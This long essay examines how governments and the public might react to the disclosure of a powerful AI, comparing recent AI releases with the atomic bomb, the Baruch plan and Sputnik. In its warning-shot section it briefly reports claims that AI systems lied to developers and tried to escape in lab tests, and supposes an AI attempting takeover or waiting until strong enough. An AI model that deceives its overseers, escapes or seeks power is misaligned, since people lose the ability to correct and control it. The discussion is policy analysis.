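# How governments and the public would receive the disclosure of a powerful AI

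## What disclosure of a powerful AI means and what could follow

A powerful AI is an AI system capable enough to change the security or economy of states. A model that could break into most of the world's computer networks would qualify, even if humans were better at other tasks. Disclosure is the moment when such a system's existence, abilities or dangers become public. If a company or government revealed a powerful AI, other governments could work together or race each other, and the public could reject, tolerate or welcome the system. For years, people trying to predict these reactions relied mainly on analogies, especially to nuclear weapons and pandemics. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they have also had a series of real AI disclosures to study.

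### What comes to light, and how

A capability disclosure reveals what a technology can do for whoever holds it, while a hazard disclosure reveals that the technology may harm everyone, including its holder. After Hiroshima, governments had reason to want a bomb of their own. After a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 and spread fallout as far as Scandinavia, even governments without reactors had reason to want everyone else's to be safer. AI announcements often carry both kinds of news, and the reaction depends largely on which kind people notice. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software helps its holder defend or attack networks, but it threatens everyone once criminals have it too.

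The route of disclosure also matters because it determines who describes the system first. Developers usually announce their own systems. In early April 2026, the US company Anthropic warned publicly about the dangers of misusing Claude Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time). The model could find vulnerabilities in all the major operating systems and browsers, according to To Vima's *Τι είναι και τι θέλει το Mythos;* (2026), a Greek newspaper report. Journalists already knew of the model from a leak. In late March, Fortune (2026) had reported on a draft blog post stored in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model.

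Governments make disclosures too, as President Truman did when he announced the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. Sometimes an accident leads to disclosure. Staff at a Swedish nuclear plant measured abnormal radiation two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, and Moscow admitted the accident only under Swedish pressure. With ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, people found out what it could do by trying it.

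A developer who announces a system chooses the date, the examples and the vocabulary. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues that frontier AI companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny. Staged release, giving a model to selected users first and to wider groups later or never, adds to that power because most outsiders cannot check the claims. Anthropic used staged release for Mythos. Britain, the only state besides the United States with access, provided a partial check. Its AI Security Institute judged the model a very strong tool but, as To Vima reports, could not say with confidence that it would succeed against well-defended systems.

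### Three outcomes that can arrive together

A coordinated response is joint action by several governments, anything from a shared information channel to a binding treaty. In a rivalry, each state tries to get ahead or to hold the others back, for example with export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The US imposed such a control in June 2026 with a directive that halted foreign use of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) examines that directive. Public acceptance means willingness to use a technology or to tolerate its use. It does not require trust, since someone can use a chatbot every day and still think its makers are reckless.

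All three can follow from the same event. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and joined a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but they kept building missiles throughout. The Mythos announcement had mixed effects within weeks. To Vima reported that the United States, Britain and India held emergency meetings, European officials asked for access and did not get it, analysts saw great anxiety in Beijing and Moscow, and a British minister welcomed the model as an upgrade. The governments held their emergency meetings separately, so these did not yet amount to a coordinated response.

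States can become rivals without ill will. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a state might train a model to find security flaws in the software of its own power grid. The same model can find flaws in its neighbour's grid. The neighbour sees the model but has to guess what the state intends to do with it, so it trains one too.

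An agreement could break the cycle, but each side would want a way to check that the other is keeping it. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are computing.

### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

Well before ChatGPT, many AI researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can, was too far off to prepare for. They expected to have time to prepare once it came closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued against waiting in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Five of the eight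 groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

On Yudkowsky's reading, nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays outwardly calm and takes the others' calm as evidence of safety. A fire alarm ends this, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

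He argues that AGI will give off smoke without setting off an alarm, because the smoke "is always going to be arguable". Even the builders misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. People outside the leading project know even less. Each milestone also has a less impressive explanation. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned in part that chess was easier than they had thought.

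Yudkowsky also distrusted the experts' confidence that AGI was distant. He once asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very sure AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. In a survey he cites, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at all work within 121 years or within 44, depending on how the question described the work.

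Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than its title suggests. He claimed that no AI event would make it common knowledge that AGI was near and that acting on this was respectable. His claim allows for events that frighten people, so a government's alarm at a hacking tool does not refute it.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts accepted about half of this argument but disputed the psychology. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) pointed out that real fire alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang as well, and the people sitting among actors still didn't leave. She thinks societies usually come to recognise a danger through accumulating evidence, long argument and a few people who speak up early and accept the embarrassment, and that the fear of looking frightened slows this process but doesn't stop it. A gradual growth of concern fits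 her account best, though Yudkowsky also expected some sober people to become unnerved shortly before the end. They disagree mainly about whether the slow process has a chance of working.

Some researchers have since tried to design an alarm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), from Arcadia Impact and The Future Society, proposes criteria for when to escalate an AI incident to the international level and tests them on real incidents. It borrows from fields that already report near misses and count related incidents together. If governments agreed on a threshold in advance and still honoured it when an incident occurred, it would supply some of the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought was missing.

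### Hope in a warning shot

Others hope for a warning shot, a visible but limited AI failure or danger that might prompt action before a catastrophe. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) counted only events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, in government and in AI research, who had dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. He doubted that anything like it would happen, because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but weak enough to fail, and those few would probably recognise their position and wait. One reply objected that by this standard COVID-19 was probably not a warning shot for pandemics either. The commenter expected plenty of smaller scandals,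 such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants threatening their users.

A definition like Kokotajlo's includes the response to the event. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that this is circular, because people promise to believe in a risk once something makes them believe in it. Defining a warning shot by the event alone is safer, since similar events have led to very different responses. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed American regulation but produced no treaty. Chernobyl, seven years later, led to two binding conventions within five months. The fallout had crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged, had the staff to draft the texts.

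*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions an AI event would have to meet to have an effect like Chernobyl's. The event would have to come early enough to matter and be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone would need to have a workable policy ready.

Turning people against development looks like the hardest of these. An AI cyberattack is also a reason to buy AI defences, and a display of AI on the battlefield makes armies want more of it. In both cases, the audience takes a hazard disclosure for a capability disclosure. The essay favours a halt to frontier development, and its grades for each scenario are subjective judgements. But there is a real example of this response. After attackers used Anthropic's model Claude in 2025, the company argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial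 for cyber defence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are gloomier still in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that the world gave "a collective shrug". COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did bring a forceful response, but part of it was directed at Iraq, a largely unrelated country whose government some American officials already wanted to topple. Both this response and the Chernobyl conventions suggest that a shock strengthens whatever plans and institutions already exist, though the result in Iraq was much worse.

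### Would governments simply take over?

Some also expected governments to seize AGI once they understood it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* states that governments will want control to the extent that they believe in AGI's potential. The United States and China could then race each other, or join forces to keep AGI from everyone else.

*Why don't governments seem to mind* (Gooen, 2021) asks why officials showed so little interest when several companies said openly that they were trying to build AGI. Gooen expected that a company would draw attention if it claimed to be building a private nuclear arsenal or tools to hack any computer on the planet. He guessed that officials took the talk of AGI for marketing. Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, replied that governments plan badly for things decades away and would pay more attention as the capabilities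 came closer. David Manheim objected to treating government as one actor. He said that the US Defense Department cannot publicly interfere with domestic business and the FBI can only enforce existing law, so an agency may be paying close attention without the public seeing it. When asked what government concern would look like, Gooen listed signs such as politicians talking about AGI in public, intelligence officers attending meetings on it, and early legislation.

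*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) quotes an adviser who said that, as of June 2025, Congress mostly did not believe AI companies' claims to be working on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the same piece, policymakers assumed that the companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry assumed that regulation would fix the problem.

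Less than a year later, Mythos "alarmed" Vice President JD Vance, and the White House, which had talked of winning the race against China, began to consider formal oversight, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026). Vance was alarmed by the prospect of cyberattacks, which is close to one of the two examples Gooen picked in 2021. This is only one case, but it suggests that officials may act on a familiar kind of danger well before they accept any general claim about AGI.

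### Comparing one disclosure with another

The same questions apply to every case, old or new:

- Who disclosed the technology?
- What did they reveal: a capability, a hazard or both?
- Who believed it?
- What did governments do within weeks, and what within years?
- How did public opinion move?

The effects of a disclosure over weeks and over years need separate answers because they often differ. In 1974 two chemists warned that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer. Industry lobbied successfully against regulation for a decade, so the warning would have looked like a failure in its first few years. Then in 1985 scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, one of the most successful environmental treaties.

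Analogies of this sort provide only limited evidence. The cases are few, and writers choose them because they are famous. A disclosure becomes famous partly because people reacted to it, so a list of well-known cases makes strong reactions look more common than they are. The cases also influence one another. For example, after Chernobyl the nuclear industry copied an inspection scheme that American operators had set up after Three Mile Island.

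AI and the atomic bomb differ in ways that probably affect the outcome of a disclosure. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, whereas anyone who steals the files of a trained AI model can copy them. Private companies build AI and sell it to the public, so millions of people judge it from their own use, which nobody could do with an atomic bomb. Past cases can show that a reaction is possible and how it came about, but there are too few of them to estimate how likely it is next time.

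## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The United States disclosed the atomic bomb by dropping one on Hiroshima. For more than a year before that, a few scientists who knew of the project had argued for telling the Soviet Union about it before the bomb was used, but their governments overruled them. Ten months after the bombing, the US government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The proposal failed, and by the autumn of 1949 the Soviet Union also had the bomb.

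### Bohr's case for telling Stalin early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, and the British told him about the bomb project. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the bomb and to open talks on controlling it. Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long passages from the memoranda he wrote at the time.

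Bohr argued that any lead would be temporary, because production would get easier and every large industrial country would eventually manage it. A country that was ahead for a few years would then live under a permanent threat. Ordinary treaties could not prevent this, because a state could prepare in secret. Governments would have to open their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another, and none would do so without a guarantee of common security. Some trust therefore had to exist before the treaty, and he thought the side with the lead could create it by speaking first.

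He also thought little would be lost by making the offer. The first conversations need only cover how each government would act if the possibilities that physicists everywhere already knew in outline became real. Even bad answers would be useful, since the allies could not judge one another's sincerity until somebody raised the question. But the offer had to come soon. In March 1945 he warned that if the United States waited until other countries were well advanced in their own preparations, its approach would look like "an attempt at coercion".

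According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr understood that an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, but he still wanted to consult its government very early.

Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression. On 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed a short secret text, which the Atomic Archive reproduces in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. In the first clause, they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project with a view to international control, and in the third they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the early attempts to control the bomb, quotes Churchill's view that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

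### The Franck Report and the remark at Potsdam

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, wrote to the War Department about how the bomb should first be revealed. The physicist James Franck was their chairman. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed setting off a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and would give it up if other countries joined in supervising it. The scientists thought that a country that built such a weapon in secret and released it without warning would have trouble persuading anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished.

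The committee had a separate argument for readers who considered international control hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay the start, because its lead was still growing. Until a bomb exploded, other governments would have to spend enormous sums without knowing whether one could be built. The committee expected the race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. It estimated that other nations would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The two arguments do not fit together well, since an explosion on an island would also have shown everyone that the bomb worked, and a pessimist who accepted the second argument should therefore have opposed any explosion.

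Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told him that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, attached a note saying that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of the next one. With this second argument, Compton was in effect defending the bombing as a way to disclose the hazard.

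A panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, did not think a demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender. But its letter, *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), on the Famous Trials website, advised telling Russia, France and China as well as Britain about the weapon before using it, and asking them for suggestions about cooperation. On 21 June Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, rejected a demonstration and favoured using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

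President Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, told Stalin after a session of the Potsdam conference on 24 July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. By his own later account, he mentioned it casually. He did not say that it was atomic or offer to discuss it. Stalin answered that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese.

Stalin had known about the project for more than three years. Lavrenti Beria, his security chief, first told him about the American and British plans in early 1942, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Truman's vagueness therefore kept very little secret, and he missed his last chance to raise control of the bomb with Stalin in person before Hiroshima.

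### The announcement and the Smyth Report

The White House announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, sixteen hours after the explosion. Most of Truman's statement disclosed the new capability. It compared the bomb's force to 20,000 tons of TNT and put the cost of the project at two billion dollars. One sentence near the end addressed the hazard and said the government would not publish the technical processes while it looked for ways to protect the country and the world from sudden destruction.

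Officials had been preparing for the bomb's disclosure since 1944. Wellerstein (2017) recounts in *The Smyth Report* that Arthur Page, a vice-president of AT&T, wrote the president's statement. William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote articles that other newspapers could draw on or copy. The planners had also worked on draft domestic legislation and ideas for international control.

The most unusual part of the plan was the Smyth Report, a technical history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department. The government released it on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Wellerstein knows of no other case in which a government published a concise history of a secret weapon within days of first using it. The report identified the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and explained nuclear fission and the chain reaction.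 It also indicated how large the effort had been and which routes to a bomb might work.

The Smyth Report left out most of what a bomb-maker would have found difficult. Its rules allowed a fact to be included if it was already known, was fairly obvious, or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics easily met these rules, but most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering did not. Oppenheimer disliked the draft chapters on his laboratory because the security rules had removed so much of its work. These omissions contributed to a lasting popular belief that physicists built the bomb more or less alone.

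The people behind the report had different reasons for publishing it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science administrators who proposed it, thought that citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared that the about 500,000 people who had worked for him would let the secrets out a little at a time unless they had a clear rule about what they could discuss. Once the report was published, they could discuss any fact in it and should assume that discussing any other was a crime. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Groves wanted to justify the money spent on the project. The British were reluctant, and Truman made the final decision himself.

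The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. The translation helped Soviet engineers in early 1946, when they were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium. The first edition also mentioned an unforeseen problem that had interfered with the Hanford reactors. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and found it. Still, the most valuable information was that a bomb could work at all, and the world had learned that on 6 August. Scientists quoted in Time expected that other countries could use any of the methods in the report to build bombs in two to five years.

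A recent Princeton magazine article called the Smyth Report a "misinformation coup". The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that Groves had stated openly in the preface that the report contained only what he could release without harming national security. Von Hippel is right that Groves told readers the report had gaps.

Groves behaved worse over radiation. According to Wellerstein, the project's leaders had expected blast and fire to kill anyone close enough to get radiation sickness. When Japanese reports of the sickness reached American newspapers on 23 August, Groves forcefully denied them because he feared they would create sympathy for the Japanese.

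### The first polls

Between 10 and 15 August 1945, Gallup asked Americans, "Do you approve or disapprove of using the new atomic bomb on Japanese cities?" In the figures that Gallup (2005) republished, 85% approved, 10% disapproved and 5% had no opinion. Later that month, Gallup found that 69% thought developing the bomb was a good thing and 17% thought it was a bad thing.

The Franck committee had doubted that the public would support such a weapon if it understood the effects, because earlier polls showed that Americans opposed using poison gas even to shorten the war. The August polls showed strong support for the bomb, but they do not quite refute the committee's guess, since few Americans yet knew much about the effects and Japan was surrendering that week.

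The wording of the polls also affected the results. In November a Roper poll for *Fortune* included a middle option of demonstrating the bomb in an unpopulated area before any attack on a city. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), 14% chose it and under 5% opposed the bombing outright. In Gallup's August poll, some of that 14% would presumably have had to choose between "approve" and "disapprove".

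Approval of the bombings later fell slowly. It was 57% in 2005, and a Pew survey in June 2025 found that 35% thought the bombings were justified, 31% thought they were not and 33% were unsure (The Japan Times, 2025).

The public had mixed views on what to do next. In September 1945 about 70% did not want to share the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. In October only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, but 67% wanted the major countries to "get together to agree that atomic bombs should never be used". Zaidi and Dafoe collected these figures from historians and a compilation of polls. They also find that domestic pressure pushed Truman to commit to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Secretary of State James Byrnes had sought any concessions from Moscow in return.

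### The plan to own the dangerous part

Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. When it didn't, he took up a proposal by Bush to share information in stages, with inspections later. In Moscow in December 1945, Stalin agreed to create a UN commission on atomic energy. The United States now needed a detailed policy, and Byrnes assigned it to a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Oppenheimer did much of the drafting.

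Their report of March 1946 started from the view that inspectors alone could not do the job. A country might run a uranium plant openly for electricity and quietly divert some of the output, and the inspectors would have to prove it. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan tried to remove the temptation:

1. A UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and operate the mining, refining and production of material from which a chain reaction can be made.
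2. The Authority alone would carry out "dangerous" work, meaning anything with a military use. A national plant doing such work would be a violation in itself, whatever its owner's intentions. The Authority would also do research on weapons, so that nobody could overtake it unnoticed.
3. Countries could still have nuclear power. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, mixed with another form of the element to spoil it for bombs, and would license and inspect their reactors.
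4. The Authority would spread its own plants among many countries. If the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil, no country would come out far ahead.
5. The United States would hand over information and then facilities in stages, and its bombs at the end.

The third step relied on denaturing, although the report itself said that a skilled state could undo it with a large effort. Within weeks, Groves and several scientists were saying publicly that it was not a reliable safeguard. The fifth step set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The plan deliberately did not address punishment for violations. It relied on openness to give early warning and therefore, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history, on American and Soviet cooperation.

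### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and got the power to change it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the resulting plan revolutionary.

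Baruch kept the Authority but weakened it by leaving mining and refining to private industry. He added swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. He also made the first step a survey of raw materials, which would have opened Soviet territory to inspection before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then withdrawn.

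Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint to Truman at the time. He wrote that the Soviets held two cards, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would either go to war or not, and a Security Council vote would hardly affect that. But Baruch had told Americans that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to give way on it.

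Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months and punish violations under their own laws. They would discuss how to ensure compliance only after the convention took effect, according to a US Energy Department history published by OSTI, and the Security Council veto would stay. The United States, the only country with bombs, would therefore have had to destroy them before discussing inspection. The American plan put inspection before disarmament, and neither side could accept going first.

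The Soviet position did change on paper. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another was keeping the agreement. In November Molotov suggested calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved within two days. In December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on reducing armaments that included much of Molotov's wording.

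At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on its report, which contained Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so it went no further. In March 1947 the Council asked for another report, and the talks continued without result.

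### Spies, and a law that shut out Britain

While diplomats discussed sharing atomic information, Congress was moving to restrict it. In February 1946 the press reported that a Soviet spy ring had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the source of the reports. Public support for international control dropped, and some scientists stopped speaking out when they heard that a congressional committee might investigate them. The reports also helped those who wanted the military to control atomic energy within the United States.

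The military lost that fight when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, gave control to a civilian commission, but it also made nearly all information about atomic weapons and fuel secret by default. Until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, the government could not exchange information even on industrial uses with any other country, including Britain.

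American secrecy was hard on the British, who had started the first serious bomb programme, folded it into the American one, and sent scientists to Los Alamos. The second clause of Roosevelt and Churchill's 1944 agreement promised full collaboration after the war, for military and commercial purposes, until both governments agreed to end it. Very few Americans had seen the agreement. Truman did not know about it when he took office, and he ignored it once he found out. The secrecy led a small group of British ministers to decide secretly, in January 1947, to build a bomb of their own, which Britain tested in October 1952.

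### A public that let the government worry

A Social Science Research Council group under the sociologist Leonard Cottrell interviewed Americans at length about the bomb in June and August 1946, before and after the US Navy's tests at Bikini in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) reported the results.

Ninety-eight percent of people had heard of the bomb, and almost nobody doubted its power. But when interviewers asked how worried people in the country were, and then "How about yourself?", half said they were not worried at all. Only a quarter said they were worried. Of those who were not worried, only about one in seven gave as a reason that the danger was unreal. Most of the others were busy or saw no point in worrying about something they could not influence. One man knew that the bomb could wipe out cities but said "I let the government worry about it". Another compared it to living in earthquake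 country.

People also held inconsistent beliefs. Most of those who gave a date expected other countries to have the bomb fairly soon, and only 2% of the whole sample said they never would. Yet more than a third thought the United States would find a defence first, because American scientists always kept ahead. A large group said the bomb made peace easier to keep because no country would dare attack the United States, though many of them had just said that other countries would soon have bombs too.

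A third of the American public could not say what the United Nations was for. Those who could were overwhelmingly against giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreigners. Most opponents had just told the interviewer that the secret would not last. People were sure that the United States would never start a war, so few considered that its monopoly on the bomb might look threatening to other countries. Many of the answers reflected distrust of Russia.

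Eberhart expected a frightening incident to change these attitudes quickly. Without one, Truman faced a public that liked the idea of world cooperation but disliked applying it to the bomb. He could negotiate without much risk, but any real concession would have lost him support at home.

### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each strong enough to produce the failure. They admit that their study, from an Oxford research centre on AI governance, covers a single case and has thin evidence from the Soviet side. Still, the causes can be sorted to some extent by date.

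Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Baruch presented his terms ten months later, so they cannot explain the decision. Better terms might not have reversed it. Holloway reads the cables as careful tactics by men who wanted to keep the United States from gaining any political advantage from its monopoly, and who may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

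Inspection was a deeper problem, because it created a severe security dilemma that no draft resolved. The Americans needed to look almost anywhere in the Soviet Union to be sure it had no secret plant, but the Soviets feared that a map of their plants would be used to pick targets for an attack. Their fear was reasonable, since several American generals argued in these years for destroying the Soviet programme before it produced a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, long associated with pacifism, suggested threatening war.

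Secrecy did most of its damage in Washington, where it left officials poorly informed. Groves told Truman that the monopoly would last a long time. Bush and Conant had estimated in 1944 that a rival could catch up in about four years, but the project's rules on who could talk to whom kept officials from properly considering such doubts. Even the military lacked basic information. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to make painful concessions to avoid an arms race. Better information might have made the American offer more generous. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a more generous offer would have been enough, given Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors and the two governments' quarrels over Europe and Iran.

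None of this fully refutes Bohr's proposal, because nobody tried it. He wanted Stalin to be told about the project in 1944, when the United States and the Soviet Union were fighting the same enemy, no bomb existed and the Soviet project was still small. Stalin already knew through his spies, and the usual objection is that telling him would therefore have changed nothing. But it also means that the United States would have given away very little, and Stalin would have heard from an ally what he was otherwise learning through espionage. Instead, he knew that the United States and Britain were building the weapon and hiding it from him.

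The better reply is that Bohr's scheme needed Stalin to open Soviet industry to foreigners, and nothing in his record suggests that he would have. He saw "scientific exchange" as a way of extracting secrets. An early approach might have made relations less bitter, and it was probably worth trying for that reason alone, but it seems unlikely to have led to inspections while Stalin ruled. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. So the Soviet programme and the inspection problem look like the main causes of the failure, while Baruch's terms and American secrecy reduced an already poor chance of agreement.

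### August 1949

In 1948 Groves was still reassuring the public, writing in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to repeat the Manhattan Project's work. He called the comparison "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Groves underestimated the Soviets, but much of the public had overestimated them, with about 60% of Americans believing in October 1947 that they were already making atomic bombs in quantity.

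The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 at a test site in Kazakhstan. That was four years after Hiroshima, the upper end of the Franck committee's estimate for overcoming the American head start. The Soviet government did not announce the test, but an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific a few days later, and on 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. The Soviet news agency replied that there had been large blasting work for construction, and falsely claimed that the country had possessed the weapon since 1947. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and the United States tested one in November 1952.

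## Sputnik in 1957 and DeepSeek in 2025

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a 184-pound aluminium ball with a radio that beeped. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released R1, an AI model about as good as one of the best American ones. Both times, a rival that most Americans believed was well behind disclosed a capability, though people who followed the field closely had been warned.

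### What the Soviets announced and what Eisenhower knew

In July 1955 the American government announced that it would put a satellite into orbit as part of the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Soviet scientists announced a satellite of their own within days and kept talking about it at conferences. On 30 September 1957, at a meeting in Washington, one of them said that his country was "on the eve of the first artificial earth satellite", according to Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*. Sputnik went up at the end of that week, and the American scientists heard the news at a party in the Soviet embassy.

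*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the warnings President Eisenhower received before the launch. An intelligence estimate of December 1955 said that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and another in March 1957 said they could do it that year. The article appeared in the CIA's own journal, and the agency has an interest in showing that it did not fail, but the estimates exist and their dates were right. The CIA could not predict the day of the launch, and one of its reports, dated 30 September, gave the impression that no launch was close.

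Advisers had also told Eisenhower that being first would matter. Nelson Rockefeller, then on his staff, wrote in May 1955 of "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket anyway. The project was unclassified, had better instruments and kept the satellite separate from the missile programmes, but it would be ready about a year later than the Army's rocket. In September 1956 the Army fired a rocket whose last stage might have reached orbit. The engineers had filled the nose cone with sand because satellites were the Navy's job, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017).

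Eisenhower had another reason to stay calm, which was that he wanted other countries to accept satellites passing over their territory so that the United States could later fly spy satellites. Sputnik crossed many borders and no government protested. According to a NASA history, a defence official told him four days after the launch that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

### Alarm in Washington, a shrug elsewhere

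At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Few of the reporters believed him. Senator Richard Russell said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon", although by his own account the CIA had kept senior members of Congress fully informed of Soviet progress. *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky". Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November.

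Secret photographs from U-2 spy planes had reassured Eisenhower that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles, if they were ahead at all. The head of the CIA advised him in November to tell the public about the photographs, but he refused. He would have had to admit that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace, and he did not want to provoke the Soviets into spending more on weapons. He asked the public to trust him without seeing the evidence, but many people did not.

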